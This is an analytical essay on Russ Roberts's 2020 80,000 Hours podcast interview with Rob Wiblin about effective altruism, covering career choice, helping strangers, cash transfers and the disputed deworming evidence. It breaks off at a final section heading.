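# Russ Roberts and Rob Wiblin on effective altruism: episode 87 of the 80,000 Hours Podcast (2020)

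## Who were the two speakers, and what did they disagree about?

Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of helping others that do the most good. Some members give part of their income to charities they judge unusually cost-effective. Others choose their careers on the same grounds, and the charity 80,000 Hours exists to advise them. In episode 87 of its podcast, released on 3 November 2020, the charity's director of research, Rob Wiblin, interviewed the American economist Russ Roberts, a sympathetic sceptic of the movement. They spoke at the end of August for about an hour and three-quarters.

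Wiblin and Harris (2020), in *Russ Roberts on whether it’s more effective to help strangers*, published the transcript with an introduction that opens on a choice. Someone wants to make the world better. Should they help their niece prepare for the SAT, the American college entrance exam, or try to join the State Department and lower the risk of a war between the United States and China? People in effective altruism would be comfortable recommending the State Department, Wiblin writes, and Roberts worries that this might be a mistake. (The niece never comes up in the conversation itself. There Wiblin weighs favours for his housemates against preventing a nuclear war, and Roberts talks about his own children.)

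Roberts was 65 and a research fellow at the Hoover Institution, a policy research centre at Stanford University. He had taken his doctorate at the University of Chicago in 1981, with a thesis on government transfer programmes under the economist Gary Becker. For decades he had mostly explained economics to the public. He had written novels about economics and a book on Adam Smith's moral thought, and had helped make two rap videos about the economists John Maynard Keynes and Friedrich Hayek. Teachers around the world play the videos in class, according to the Milken Institute's *Russ Roberts*. Above all, he hosted EconTalk, a weekly interview podcast that he founded in 2006, according to the Hoover Institution. He calls himself a classical liberal, meaning he favours individual freedom, free markets and limited government, and he distrusts large plans for other people's lives.

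Wiblin had started listening to EconTalk in 2008 as an economics undergraduate and had heard all of its roughly 750 episodes, many of them more than once. He estimated that he had listened to Roberts for 300 to 500 hours. He wanted Roberts as a guest because he thinks disagreement from clever people he otherwise agrees with is especially valuable. Knowing Roberts's opinions so well also let him skip the usual half hour of exposition and go straight to the points where the two might differ. Roberts was interested because he was writing *Wild Problems*, a book on how far data can guide decisions under uncertainty, which he later discussed with The Hub (2022). EconTalk also released the conversation on its own feed, describing it as an interview with its host about charity, the reliability of data, and utilitarianism.

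Those were Wiblin's three planned topics. Effective altruism and career choice took up about the first 69 minutes. Empirical research, including a long exchange about whether a survey could help someone decide to have children, took up the next 25, and utilitarianism took up the last 13.

### The reasoning behind the State Department

The case for diplomacy over tutoring rests on expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability:

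EV = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + p₃v₃ + …

In an invented example, tutoring has a 90% chance of helping one niece. If that help is worth 1 unit, the expected value of tutoring is 0.9. A diplomat has a one-in-a-million chance of averting a war that would kill ten million people. If each life is worth 100 units, the expected value of the diplomat's work is 0.000001 × 10,000,000 × 100 = 1,000. Although the diplomat will almost certainly achieve nothing, the expected value of this work is more than a thousand times that of tutoring.

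The result depends on the one-in-a-million chance of preventing the war. If the same career is equally likely to provoke the war, the two effects cancel out and the expected value is zero. If it is even slightly more likely to provoke the war, the diplomat would probably have done better to stay at home with the niece. Neither man works through figures like these in the interview, but much of Roberts's scepticism is doubt that anybody can estimate the probabilities, or even tell whether the expected value is positive or negative. Wiblin grants that work on nuclear war can easily backfire, but he still thinks that, on balance, it is the better bet for someone who wants to help the largest number of people in the biggest way.

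Adding up gains also requires a rule for whose gains count. Utilitarianism provides one. It holds that the right act is the one that produces the greatest total wellbeing, counting everyone equally, so one's niece gets no extra weight. Effective altruism does not strictly require utilitarianism, because a donor can want money to go as far as possible without believing that the right act is always the one with the largest total. Roberts linked the two more closely, telling Wiblin that utilitarianism "underlies" the movement. Wiblin said he was "pretty enthusiastic" about utilitarianism, so the distinction mattered less in this interview than it might have.

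### What Roberts had already told MacAskill and Singer

Roberts knew effective altruism largely through guests on his own programme. The first was William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher and a founder of the movement, who came on to discuss his book *Doing Good Better*. The *Media Coverage* list on MacAskill's website dates the episode to 7 September 2015. MacAskill wanted donors to rely on scientific assessments of what works, and Roberts questioned how reliable they are, according to the programme summary reprinted in the blog post *EconTalk for two weeks* (2015).

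Much of MacAskill's case depends on how much charities differ in effectiveness. In an interview with the philosopher Peter Singer, which Singer published as *New podcast release*, he says a highly effective organisation does hundreds or even thousands of times as much good as an average one. He says $5,000 can save a child's life, or give someone in a rich country perhaps one extra month of life. If the gap is anywhere near that large, a donor who chooses carelessly loses nearly all the good the money could have done.

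Singer had appeared on Roberts's programme six months before the Wiblin interview. In EconTalk's *Peter Singer on The Life You Can Save* (2020), released on 17 February, he argued that people with a high standard of living can and should give up some luxuries and donate the money to reduce poverty and suffering in poor countries.

In these two conversations, Roberts had already said most of what he would later tell Wiblin. He accepted that outsiders can relieve suffering, but he also cared about what he called flourishing, which meant people having the chance to use their skills in ways that are exhilarating and meaningful and give them dignity. He thought rich Westerners know very little about that. In his view, they don't even know how to sustain the markets that support their own standard of living, so he considered it a bit of hubris to suppose they could produce the same thing in a different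 culture.

He applied the same caution to simple gifts. He did not object to a family using a malaria net for fishing if they thought that was best, since parents may well worry more about feeding their children than about malaria. He said he found the expected-value argument for giving very persuasive, because a small sum is worth spending on a large possible improvement. But he doubted that donors know much about how to spend the money well.

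The distinction between relief and flourishing affects what evidence a donor can hope for, because researchers can count malaria cases much more easily than they can measure dignity. A movement that relies on measurement could therefore end up funding relief without ever deciding that relief matters more. Someone who accepts this might still reply that a child who dies of malaria cannot flourish, and I suspect that is why Roberts never treats the distinction as a reason to stop giving.

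### How 80,000 Hours tells people to choose a career

Wiblin thought his own organisation, 80,000 Hours, had most to say about careers. Its founder, Benjamin Todd, explains in EconTalk's *Making Your 80,000 Hours Count* (2026) that the name refers to the length of a working life, at 40 hours a week for 50 weeks a year over 40 years. Wiblin told Roberts that the organisation's career advice was a rough sequence.

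Wiblin's advice starts with choosing one of the world's problems. A person considers how many people it affects and how badly, and whether those already working on it have left any easy gains. They also consider whether some systemic reason makes it insoluble, and whether later generations could deal with it just as well. They then look for where they can make the most difference, which usually means finding the bottleneck. Sometimes the bottleneck is money, so they might take a well-paid job and donate. Sometimes it is ideas or skills. Wiblin often points people towards government policy, because governments spend so much, and towards fundamental research, because other people build on it.

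Personal fit comes next, since there is no point recommending research to someone without the disposition for it. Early in their careers, people should build what 80,000 Hours calls career capital (skills, contacts and a sense of what they are good at), because they will have decades to use it.

Roberts called every one of these factors reasonable and the whole approach "a variation really of expected value theory", but asked how anyone is supposed to trade the factors off. He had majored in economics because he turned out to be good at it as a freshman, and at 17 he had "zero idea" that he would go on to make podcasts, novels and rap videos. He did not think anybody could say, even in hindsight, whether his life would have been worse if he had become an English professor and taught perhaps a hundred students a year to love William Faulkner or Alexander Pope.

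Wiblin replied that 80,000 Hours does not try to measure such things exactly. It offers tools for making slightly better decisions, and a young person who has never thought about career capital will probably choose a little better after thinking about it. This claim is modest and hard to object to, but if nobody can tell afterwards whether one career did more good than another, it is also hard to tell whether the advice helped. Wiblin came close to conceding this when Roberts asked whether a person can master living well, as they might master golf. He said no, partly because the feedback on career choice is "very bad" and "you only get one go". He suggested running a business as a closer comparison, because people get better at it but even the best still make lots of mistakes.

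Roberts offered his own life as a harder case. He guessed that he had ten good years left, and asked whether he should keep making EconTalk, retire to look after his 87-year-old mother, write songs in praise of free markets, or volunteer at a food kitchen. He also suggested that the world's most pressing problem might be a lack of kindness, and said he would have no idea where to start on it. Wiblin responded to the point about kindness, which he thought was close to "positively shaping human values", an item already on his organisation's list, though he would want to narrow it to a part where progress looked likely. He never returned to how Roberts should spend his ten years, which is a pity because it was the one chance to apply the method to a real person.

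### Seven worries, and how many of them rest on misunderstanding

In their introduction, Wiblin and Harris list seven concerns that they attribute to Roberts:

- effective altruists focus too much on what they can measure;
- they are too confident that they have found the best thing to do;
- they believe the results of social science and medical experiments too readily;
- by urging people to care about strangers, who are naturally harder to care for, they may weaken altruism;
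- they think they can predictably help strangers whom they do not understand well enough;
- they add up wellbeing across people when this is inappropriate;
- they encourage people into careers they will not enjoy.

The list is the hosts' summary, and it includes a point about unenjoyable careers that Roberts never really argues in the conversation. Wiblin answers it anyway in the introduction, saying that people should occasionally take a job they dislike for its impact, but that such situations are "few and far between".

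The two men also agreed on a fair amount. Roberts tries to give 10% of his after-tax income to charity. He called the movement's attention to outcomes "a really fantastic idea", because donors can easily feel good about their sacrifice without asking whether it helped anyone. But he doubted whether "science or statistics or data" can reliably direct the money.

Wiblin's main defence was that several of the worries rest on misunderstandings of effective altruism, or at least of 80,000 Hours. He said donors are probably a minority of the movement by now, and he thought it had emphasised giving in the early 2010s partly because people found giving easier to grasp. He cares most about humanity's long-term future and about politics and institutions, and nobody can run a randomised controlled trial (a study that assigns people or places to a treatment by chance, so that later differences can be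 attributed to the treatment) on most of that. 80,000 Hours does no research of its own into which charities are best, and the claim to know the best charity makes him "cringe".

This is convincing as a description of Wiblin's own views, and it makes the complaints about measurement and overconfidence much weaker when applied to him. It is less convincing as an account of where Roberts went wrong. The 2015 summary of the MacAskill interview already mentions choosing a career for its impact, so that side of the movement was not new to Roberts. According to the same summary, MacAskill recommended something close to the picture of charity as a science that Wiblin disowned. Roberts had heard one of the founders correctly, and Wiblin was speaking for a different part of the movement. Roberts accepted that there were other parts but insisted that where to donate was still "a huge part" of it, and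 he brought up deworming as a cause that donors had once heard was the obvious choice.

Wiblin writes that "Russ and I disagree about how much we really disagree", but he names two disagreements that he thinks are real: whether helping strangers is more effective than helping people you know, and whether anyone can add up wellbeing across different people.

Wiblin's shift of focus from bed nets to diplomacy answers the charge of caring only about what one can measure, but it also directs the movement's efforts to areas where the evidence is thinner and mistakes are harder to notice. Roberts saw this difficulty at once. He said he had some idea how to become a better father, but when it came to improving relations between his own country and Russia, China or Sweden, "I don't know how to start that."

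## Is it better to help people you know or strangers?

Roberts had two reasons for starting close to home, and he moves freely between them in the transcript that Wiblin and Harris published. The first is that people know what their family and friends need but mostly don't know what strangers need. The second is that people help because of who they are and whom they are attached to, so a morality that tells them to care equally about everyone might leave them doing less good. Either could be true without the other, since a donor can care intensely about Kenyans and still waste the money, or know exactly what would help and still prefer to spend it on something else.

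### The alcoholic brother and the measles vaccine

Roberts's main example of the knowledge problem was alcoholism. If he meets a homeless man with drink on his breath, he gives him a dollar, knowing that it will probably go on more drink. Food would be no better, since the man could then spend his food money on alcohol, and cash at least treats him as an adult. With a brother or sister, Roberts would know much more about "where they've been and where they could go". He would stop serving alcohol when they came to dinner. He might even go to their house and help clear out the bottles against their will, which would not come easily to a classical liberal. He could also change his approach from one day to the next, which no national programme can do, and he would never want a government to intervene in the same way. (His actual brother and sister, he added, are fine.)

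Wiblin agreed completely about alcoholism but thought it was the wrong comparison. People who work on global health would say they are choosing between a friend with alcoholism and a stranger who needs a measles vaccine or a cheap course of antibiotics. Antibiotics are "not super contextual," he said, because they cure bacterial infections most of the time, in most places. The strangers are also often too poor to buy these things themselves, so they gain more from the same money.

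I think this reply narrows Roberts's argument considerably. How much it helps to know someone depends on what is wrong with them, and alcoholism is close to the hardest problem for an outsider to help with. A loving sister has no special insight into a bacterial infection. Roberts responded by citing deworming, which had also looked simple until researchers began to dispute its benefits. That is a reason to check whether a treatment works, but knowing the patient would not answer that question.

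### Cash for people the donor has never met

Roberts doesn't know what the homeless man needs, so he gives him a dollar and lets him decide. He applied the same reasoning to very poor people abroad when he interviewed Benjamin Todd for EconTalk on 6 May 2026. In the transcript from the Hoover Institution (2026), he calls money "a pretty good way" to help when the giver lacks information, because recipients will spend it on their own wellbeing. He still thought giving people money is often a bad idea, since it can weaken their agency and motivation, but he found it very hard to object when the alternative was starvation.

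Todd's example was GiveDirectly, a charity that sends cash by mobile phone to some of the world's poorest people. *Can Cash Transfers Save Lives?* (Walker, Shankar and colleagues, 2025) measured how its grants affected child survival in western Kenya. Researchers randomly chose which of 653 villages received the programme. In those villages, GiveDirectly enrolled every household with a thatched roof, a rough sign of poverty. Slightly more than a third of households qualified, and each received $1,000, about 75% of a year's household spending, in three payments over eight months. The researchers also randomised whether one-third or two-thirds of the villages in an area received money, so that they could estimate the effect of cash arriving nearby.

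In 2023 fieldworkers asked families about their past births and recorded more than 100,000. The main results come from 6,347 births in eligible households between 2015 and 2017, when GiveDirectly was making the payments. In comparison villages, 40.2 of every 1,000 babies died before their first birthday. The cash reduced that number by 19.5, or 48%, and reduced deaths before the age of five by 45%. A simpler analysis, which does not account for how the money spread from village to village, gives reductions of 44% and 31%. The estimate for infants depends less on the method than the estimate for all children under five.

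The benefit depended heavily on when families received the money. Babies whose families were receiving money in the month of birth had 39.7 fewer deaths per 1,000 births, or about one fewer for every 25 births. When the last payment came before the final three months of pregnancy, the researchers found essentially no benefit. After the programme ended, infant mortality in the villages returned to the level in the comparison villages.

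In families that received the money, women in late pregnancy or the first three months after a birth worked 24 fewer hours a week, a drop of 53%, and hospital deliveries rose by 45%. Few donors in London or Maryland would have thought of paying pregnant women in Kenya to rest. Roberts is right that local knowledge matters, but the recipients already had it, and cash let them use it. Still, the donor didn't know who was pregnant, so much of the money came at the wrong time to save a baby. A charity can find that out without knowing anyone as well as Roberts knows his brother.

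The figures rely on relatives' memories of births and deaths, some of them many years old, although Walker and colleagues found no significant difference between the two groups of villages before the payments began. They also measure only survival, while Roberts cares about dignity and meaningful work too. Still, the charity knew little about these families beyond what their roofs were made of, so the results are strong evidence against the idea that outsiders must understand people closely before they can help them.

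### Where would anyone start with China?

Roberts agreed that reducing the risk of a military confrontation with China would be very good. But he said that working on it would take "a lifetime just to get started," because he would need to study history and past failures, how Americans' political preferences combine into policy, and Chinese culture, politics and decision-making.

Wiblin replied that this is why people need a community of hundreds or thousands. Some can study the history and write papers, and others can use those papers inside government. Someone choosing a career could then decide within ten years rather than after 50, when they would have retired. Roberts called this "a great point", but asked how anyone would know which experts to follow. He said the State Department already has the job and has often made things worse.

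Roberts also thought that complexity was only part of the problem, because officials have their own interests. He gave the example of *The Wire*, a television series about the Baltimore drug trade in which police officers care about promotion and some dealers are just trying to support their families. He thought it would be a bad idea to leave the drug war to the police simply because they are the experts. The same argument could apply to effective altruism, since its researchers also have jobs and reputations to protect, though Roberts did not make this point. Wiblin replied that people can specialise, and that someone who has spent decades preparing for pandemics can make suggestions that help "at better than even odds".

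Roberts preferred to do fewer things together and more locally. He called the League of Nations and the United Nations "utter disasters and failures, for the most part". He worried that a world government powerful enough to stop climate change might fall into the hands of a tyrant, so he would rather follow the essayist Nassim Nicholas Taleb's advice and decentralise, like Switzerland. He accepted that this would mean handling some global problems worse and adapting to the results. Wiblin said people in effective altruism discuss such dangers all the time, including whether a solution might make global totalitarianism more likely. Local adaptation also seems to be a much better plan for a warmer climate than for nuclear war.

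Wiblin's case finally rests on the size of the stakes. With invented numbers, suppose that someone can save ten lives for certain through health work, or can spend a career on relations between the United States and China, where a war would kill 100 million people. If *p* is the chance that their work prevents the war and *q* is the chance that it causes one, then:

expected lives saved = (*p* − *q*) × 100,000,000

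If *p* is three in a million and *q* is two in a million, the answer is 100 lives, ten times as many as the health work would save. If *q* is 3.1 in a million, the answer is minus ten lives. The two careers are equal when *p* exceeds *q* by one in ten million.

Nobody can measure a difference that small. The fall in infant deaths in Kenya was nearly 200,000 times larger, and the researchers needed thousands of births to establish it. There is only one history of relations between the United States and China, so there is no comparison group. A thousand people in Wiblin's community could together shift the risk by one in 10,000, but nobody could observe that either. If they all relied on the same mistaken analysis, their errors would add up.

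Roberts's objection about knowledge is therefore considerably stronger against diplomacy than against bed nets, but that doesn't prove him right. Someone who stays at home because diplomacy looks hopeless is also guessing at *p* and *q*. The answer depends on whether careful people who study foreign policy do even slightly better than chance, which would be enough with stakes this large. Roberts cited some failed institutions and Wiblin described a thoughtful community, but neither offered evidence that would settle the question.

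Wiblin pointed out that many effective altruists share these doubts and therefore prefer global health, cash transfers or developing alternatives to meat. He could almost imagine Roberts as an even more pessimistic member of the movement. Roberts said he didn't think those people were right either, a position the Kenyan results make harder to defend.

### Gander and the birthday party

The argument about motive began with Roberts's remarks on kindness. He wondered whether someone who wanted to spread it should become a psychotherapist, take up meditation, go into religion, or argue for atheism on the grounds that religion divides people. Wiblin connected kindness with widening the moral circle to include every conscious being. The moral circle is the set of beings whose interests a person or society takes into account. But Roberts meant kindness to "our family, our friends, our colleagues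 at work", and he was not sure that a wider circle would produce more of it.

Roberts's example was Gander, a small town in Newfoundland, Canada. When the United States closed its airspace on 11 September 2001, dozens of planes had to land there, and residents took in thousands of stranded passengers. Roberts knew the story from the Broadway musical *Come From Away*. As he understood it, they helped because that was what Newfoundlanders did, and he called their achievement "partly the result of a narrowness of moral focus". He doubted that people would have done the same if they had been taught not to feel rooted in a place.

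Gander is a good example of local pride making people generous, but the people its residents helped were complete strangers. The example supports Roberts's view of where the motive to help comes from, but it gives no reason to reserve help for one's own community. It is also in tension with his argument about knowledge, since the residents could see that the passengers needed food and somewhere to sleep without knowing them.

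Roberts also said that, under modern utilitarian thought, he should be ashamed of giving his four-year-old a fancy birthday party when the money could buy bed nets. He feared that a parent who accepted this might give more to charity but "might be a really bad dad", unable to read to a child at night without thinking of the consulting work that could pay for more nets.

Wiblin did not defend the attack on the party. He said that effective altruists are "the ultimate pragmatists", so if telling people to care about everyone made them more selfish, that would be a good reason to stop. But he thought that danger was a long way off, because most people could care somewhat more about foreigners and farm animals without neglecting their children. Todd gave a more direct answer in 2026, telling Roberts that he has different spheres in his life, one of which is making the world better, and tries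 to do what is best within each. On that view, people don't have to weigh every pound they spend on a party against buying bed nets.

They also disagreed about history. Wiblin thought that widening the circle of moral concern had worked well so far. He said that hardly anyone in ancient Greece or Rome, even former slaves, had suggested abolishing slavery. Roberts agreed that the end of slavery and the growing respect for women and gay people were clear gains, but asked, "Are we really better people?" He pointed to Stalin's Russia and Hitler's Germany, and to perhaps a hundred million dead. Wiblin replied that people's morals had improved, but their power to do harm had grown much faster. Nazi Germany seems weak evidence against widening the circle, since its crimes depended on excluding people from that circle. Stalin's Russia supports Roberts's point better, because its regime committed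 atrocities in the name of a better future for humanity.

### Do impartial people neglect those close to them?

The available studies do not test Roberts's claim directly. In a direct test, researchers would encourage a randomly chosen group to care more about distant strangers, then check whether they became worse parents, friends or neighbours. Psychologists have come closest by studying impartial beneficence, which *Beyond Sacrificial Harm* defines as the view that people must give distant strangers as much moral weight as their closest relatives. This view goes well beyond a willingness to make sacrifices for strangers, which is already praiseworthy in ordinary morality and which Roberts practises himself.

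Other people seem wary of those who hold this view. In all four studies in *The costs of being consequentialist*, participants thought that an impartial person would be less loyal and a worse friend and spouse, even when they did not rate that person as less moral or less warm. *The Effect of Impartial Beneficence on Bystander Cooperation Behavior* reports three experiments with a total of 1,378 people, in which bystanders cooperated less with an impartial person than with a partial one. The difference came from how warm they thought the person was, not how competent. These findings suggest that impartial people may be at a social disadvantage, but the participants' suspicions about them could be wrong.

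In *Moral Universalism*, Enke, Rodríguez-Padilla and Zimmermann (2021) surveyed about 6,600 Americans. Participants repeatedly divided an imaginary $100 between a stranger and someone from one of their own groups, such as a relative, neighbour or colleague, and answered similar questions about trust. The researchers called people universalists if they treated the two more equally. Universalists reported having fewer friends, seeing them less often and feeling lonelier, as Roberts might have predicted. But universalism had no meaningful link with how often people gave or received help in their community, which is closer to what he was worried about. Universalists also gave less to local causes and more to global ones.

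All of this comes from people's own reports, and the causation could run the other way, since someone with few friends has fewer people to favour. The division task also fixes the total, so a stranger can gain only if someone closer loses. Real generosity may not work like that. *Unselfish traits and social decision-making patterns* compares extraordinary altruists with other people, using a standard formula for how generosity falls with social distance:

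*v* = *V*₀ / (1 + *kN*)

Here *v* is how much someone will give up for another person, *V*₀ is the starting value, and *N* is the social distance, from 1 for a spouse or child to 100 for a stranger. *k* sets how steeply generosity falls with distance. With a hypothetical starting value of $100, someone whose *k* is 0.05 would give up about $95 for a spouse and $17 for a stranger. If *k* were 0.01, the amounts would be about $99 and $50. The altruists in the study valued the welfare of distant others more than other people did, and the formula allows for that without their valuing a spouse any less. Roberts's objection depends on whether moral arguments can make an ordinary person more like these altruists, or only get them to divide the same concern differently.

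### Cheap books, kind doctors and callousness

By the time he interviewed Todd, Roberts was president of Shalem College in Jerusalem, and he still defended modest ways of doing good. He said he would not think less of Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, if Bezos had only made books cheaper and easier to buy and had saved no lives. Todd agreed that making the world wealthier is good. He added that another company would probably have done the same thing a little later, and that Bezos could do far more good by giving his money away effectively.

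They had a similar exchange about medicine. Todd estimates that a doctor in Britain saves about one life for every ten years of work, partly because someone else would have filled the place at medical school. Roberts replied that whoever takes the place can still be a kinder doctor, one who delivers bad news with love and empathy. This reply has merit because it accepts Todd's reasoning. If the important operations would happen anyway, much of the difference a particular doctor makes lies in how kindly they treat patients. Todd agreed that being nice matters but wanted people to think about threats to civilisation too.

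Roberts then asked why so few people give even 10% of their income when the money could transform several lives. In his first explanation, he returned to his argument about motive and said that people throughout history have been generous to those they know or resemble. He called the movement "impossibly bold" for telling people to "overcome your nature" and give to someone unlike them, who can't thank them or give feedback.

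Todd doubted that distance explained much, because most Americans give only a few per cent of their income even though they could help people they can see. He found it even odder that people happily accept a huge pay cut to become teachers. When he told his mother that he would donate 10% of his income, she worried about how he could afford it. He thought she would not have worried if he had become a teacher and given up far more, and he attributed the difference to social norms.

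Roberts granted that some reasons for not giving were good, such as doubt about whether the money works, but said most of it was "just callousness probably". A little later he softened this to self-interest. He also imagined Todd offering to carry 10% of his income to a poor country, said he would refuse, and wondered whether his reasons were "just excuses". He has the problem of trust within his own community too, where he gives money to a rabbi for poor families at Passover even though he wonders how carefully the rabbi hands it out.

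If callousness is the main reason, the knowledge argument explains much less about why people don't give than it seemed to in 2020. The motive argument still holds, but it need not favour giving locally. Todd advised people working on distant problems to find engaging work and good colleagues to keep them going when they can't see the results. Roberts gives his own 10% because, as a Jew, he regards it as a religious obligation.

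## How far can studies tell donors what works?

Deworming was Roberts's main evidence that donors trust studies too readily. He told Wiblin that it had long been "the obvious, only choice" for people who wanted their money to do good. By his account, the advice rested on one randomised controlled trial. Other researchers then questioned it, and a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of others) suggested the benefits were limited and might vary by place and time. Much of this is right, but he left out the evidence that mattered most to GiveWell, the charity evaluator whose advice he and Wiblin later discussed.

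### A trial in 75 Kenyan schools

Deworming pills cost so little that programmes usually treat every child in a school without testing anyone for worms. *Worms* (Miguel and Kremer, 2004) evaluated one such programme in western Kenya. The programme divided 75 schools into three groups of 25, which began treatment in 1998, 1999 and 2001, so that the schools still waiting could serve as a comparison. The researchers compared whole schools because treated children pass on fewer worms, so comparing treated and untreated classmates would have missed part of the benefit.

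Absenteeism fell by a quarter in the treated schools, and untreated children nearby also had fewer worms and attended school more. Test scores did not improve. Wiblin told Roberts that the early study had shown extraordinary gains in income and educational achievement, but the income result came from a follow-up about ten years later. In that follow-up, Baird and colleagues (2011) found that people from the schools treated earlier had much higher incomes, although the effect was clear only among those working for wages.

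GiveWell's *New deworming reanalyses and Cochrane review* describes two teams' 2015 reanalyses of the original data. Aiken and colleagues found that, because of a coding error, Miguel and Kremer had counted only the 12 nearest schools when they estimated the benefit to neighbouring schools. Correcting the error reduced the total effect on attendance from 7.5 percentage points to 3.9, which was no longer statistically significant. Much of the new uncertainty came from schools three to six kilometres away, and the benefit to schools within three kilometres remained.

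Davey and colleagues analysed the trial using epidemiologists' methods. When they analysed each year separately, they found attendance 5.5 points higher in treated schools in the first year and 2.2 points higher in the second, with weak evidence for either effect. Pooling the years gave strong evidence, but the pooled effect was larger than the effect in either year. They suspected this was because the second group of schools had switched from comparison to treatment halfway through, so the pooled result partly reflected a before-and-after comparison, not just the experimental one. Defenders of the trial replied in *The Case for Mass Treatment of Intestinal Helminths in Endemic Areas* that its main findings had all survived.

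The larger reviews were less encouraging. Cochrane (2015), an organisation that reviews medical evidence, accepted that the drugs greatly reduce infections but questioned the wider benefits. The reviewers' institution, the Liverpool School of Tropical Medicine, went further in *Educational and economic benefits of deworming children questioned by Cochrane systematic review* (2015), announcing that large programmes do not bring the educational and economic benefits their supporters claim. GiveWell (2017) reports that a 2016 Campbell Collaboration review of 56 short-term randomised studies found little effect from treating soil-transmitted worms, and a possible gain in weight from treating schistosomiasis, a disease caught from infested water. Kevin Croke and colleagues got more information out of the existing trials and found that deworming did increase children's weight.

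None of this settled whether deworming raises adult incomes. Cochrane had excluded the study by Baird and colleagues because its comparison group eventually received treatment. That rule would exclude nearly every long-term follow-up, since researchers can't justify leaving children with worms for decades to preserve a comparison group. But a large rise in income is harder to believe when children's health and test scores barely improve, and GiveWell accepted that this should lower confidence in the result.

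Hamory and colleagues (2021) then followed the Kenyan pupils for up to 20 years. Those who had received two to three extra years of deworming spent 14% more as adults and earned 13% more per hour. This was a new follow-up of the same trial, so it could not show whether the result would hold elsewhere. SoGive's *Economic losers* argues that some of the gain may have come at the expense of other workers, if dewormed children got better jobs that others would otherwise have had. Happier Lives Institute's *Deworming charities comprehensive summary* reports that the effects on wellbeing, measured in the same Kenyan survey, were small, some positive and some negative, and not statistically significant.

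The case for deworming rested almost entirely on one trial. GiveWell (2016) says its recommendation "relies heavily" on the Kenyan trial and its follow-up. It also cites a study of the American South, where incomes rose especially fast after deworming campaigns in the early 20th century, and evidence of higher test scores in parts of Uganda. The Ugandan evidence came from a separate randomised trial, which treated preschool children between 2000 and 2003. Croke and Atun (2019), in *The long run impact of early childhood deworming on numeracy and literacy*, compared treated and untreated villages seven to twelve years after the trial ended.

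Roberts's remark about place and time may be his best point. El Niño floods made worm infections unusually heavy in western Kenya in 1998. Even before allowing for the floods, GiveWell estimated that infections there were four or five times as heavy as in the places where its recommended charities worked. A perfectly conducted trial could therefore measure the effect of treatment on those children correctly and still be a poor guide to its effect on children elsewhere. Other aid programmes have the same problem. Pomona College's course notes, *Effective Altruism* (2024), quote a report on the economist Eva Vivalt's finding that the results of most kinds of programme vary widely from study to study.

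### A bet on cheap pills

Wiblin defended GiveWell by saying it had never claimed to be sure about deworming. He recalled it telling donors that the treatment might do nothing but was cheap enough to be worth the risk. He put the chance that deworming worked as well as in the trial at 20%, and the chance that it had a smaller effect at another 20%.

Suppose that treating a child costs $1, and that the full effect is worth $100 to the child and the smaller effect $20. These payoffs are invented. The expected value is:

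(0.20 × $100) + (0.20 × $20) + (0.60 × $0) = $24

The pill probably does nothing, but each dollar spent on it produces $24 of benefit on average. Its side effects are minor, so unlike diplomacy, it is unlikely to backfire badly.

GiveWell's published figures were far more pessimistic than Wiblin's. GiveWell wrote in *Our updated top charities for giving season 2015* (2015) that most of its staff would agree that deworming was "more likely than not to have very little or no impact". Its model implied at most a 1–2% chance of effects like those in the trials. GiveWell explained the next year that this percentage was a multiplier that accounted for the possibility of smaller effects as well as none. With a multiplier of 1.5%, the invented $100 benefit becomes $1.50.

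Even after this discount, GiveWell estimated that deworming did five to ten times as much good per dollar as giving people cash. Taken at face value, the trial results would therefore have made it 250 to 1,000 times as good. The recommendation depended on multiplying a very large estimate by a very small fraction, and no trial can establish whether that fraction should be 2% or 0.2%. At 0.2%, deworming would have been between half and twice as good as cash.

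Wiblin thought charities could expand deworming while researchers ran follow-up studies. But in 2016 GiveWell did not expect a good replication in the foreseeable future. Infections had become lighter, so a new trial would have to include a very large number of children, and researchers would then have to wait ten years or more to measure their earnings. By then, the big health funders might already be paying for deworming everywhere.

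Roberts could still be wrong to treat a disputed trial as a reason not to give, because keeping the money until the dispute ends is also a decision. In another post, GiveWell borrows a distinction from the statistician John Tukey between reaching a conclusion and making a decision. Cochrane similarly tells its reviewers not to make recommendations.

GiveWell eventually became more cautious. In August 2022 it removed four deworming programmes from its list of top charities because their effects were too uncertain, according to Devex's *GiveWell drops four deworming programs*. Evidence Action, one of the charities affected, presented the move differently in *A Change in Designation, Not Evaluation*.

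GiveWell has continued to make smaller grants. In *Evidence Action's Deworm the World*, which covers a $4.4 million grant from March 2024, GiveWell judges that mass treatment is probably still cost-effective in places without much previous deworming. In May 2025 it recommended another $1.4 million to extend support in four Nigerian states and pay for a final year in Kenya and one province of Pakistan. GiveWell admits in its *Lookback* (2026) that it had not paid for surveys of how many children in India were receiving treatment before its support began, which made it hard to tell how much difference the money had made.

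### Where the caveats went

Roberts didn't dispute Wiblin's account of GiveWell's advice, but said it "wasn't the way it was conveyed to my consciousness". He remembered the advice as closer to a "no brainer" that named three charities to give to, or maybe two. He acknowledged that other people might have left out GiveWell's doubts, or that he might have missed them himself.

His memory was fairly good. GiveWell's *Top charities for holiday season 2011* names two top charities, one of them a deworming charity, and says they carry out "proven, cost-effective programs". It doesn't mention a large chance of no effect. GiveWell's *Our top charities for the 2012 giving season*, published a year later, names three top charities and rates the evidence for deworming "fairly strong" and its cost-effectiveness "highly uncertain".

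But deworming was never GiveWell's "only choice". In 2012 GiveWell suggested that donors give 70% of their money to malaria nets, 20% to cash transfers and 10% to deworming. It ranked the nets charity first in 2015 too. A donor could easily have missed that year's blunt warning about deworming, which comes well down a very long post. The summary table above it gives the estimate of ten times the value of cash and lists the case for impact as "moderate".

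People who repeat a recommendation have good reasons to shorten it. Wiblin suggested that some groups leave out the doubts because they think sounding confident raises more money. Gawker's *The World's Most Effective Charities For Helping the Poor* repeated GiveWell's phrase about "proven" charities and promised readers "the maximum possible good". More recently, Evidence Action's *Giving Multiplier × Deworm the World* tells donors that deworming increases attendance, weight and future earnings, and advertises a return of $169 for every dollar. Giving What We Can's *Schistosomiasis Control Initiative* did mention the academic debate, so a group could keep the caveat if it wanted to.

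GiveWell was also under some pressure to sound more confident. In *Combination Deworming Program Review*, Thompson, an outside reviewer of its deworming page, complained of "unnecessary hedging" that might undermine donors' confidence. All this means that careful wording on GiveWell's website only partly answered Roberts, who was asking what donors come away believing. It doesn't show that GiveWell's reasoning was bad.

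### Florida, a gorilla and a six-foot fan

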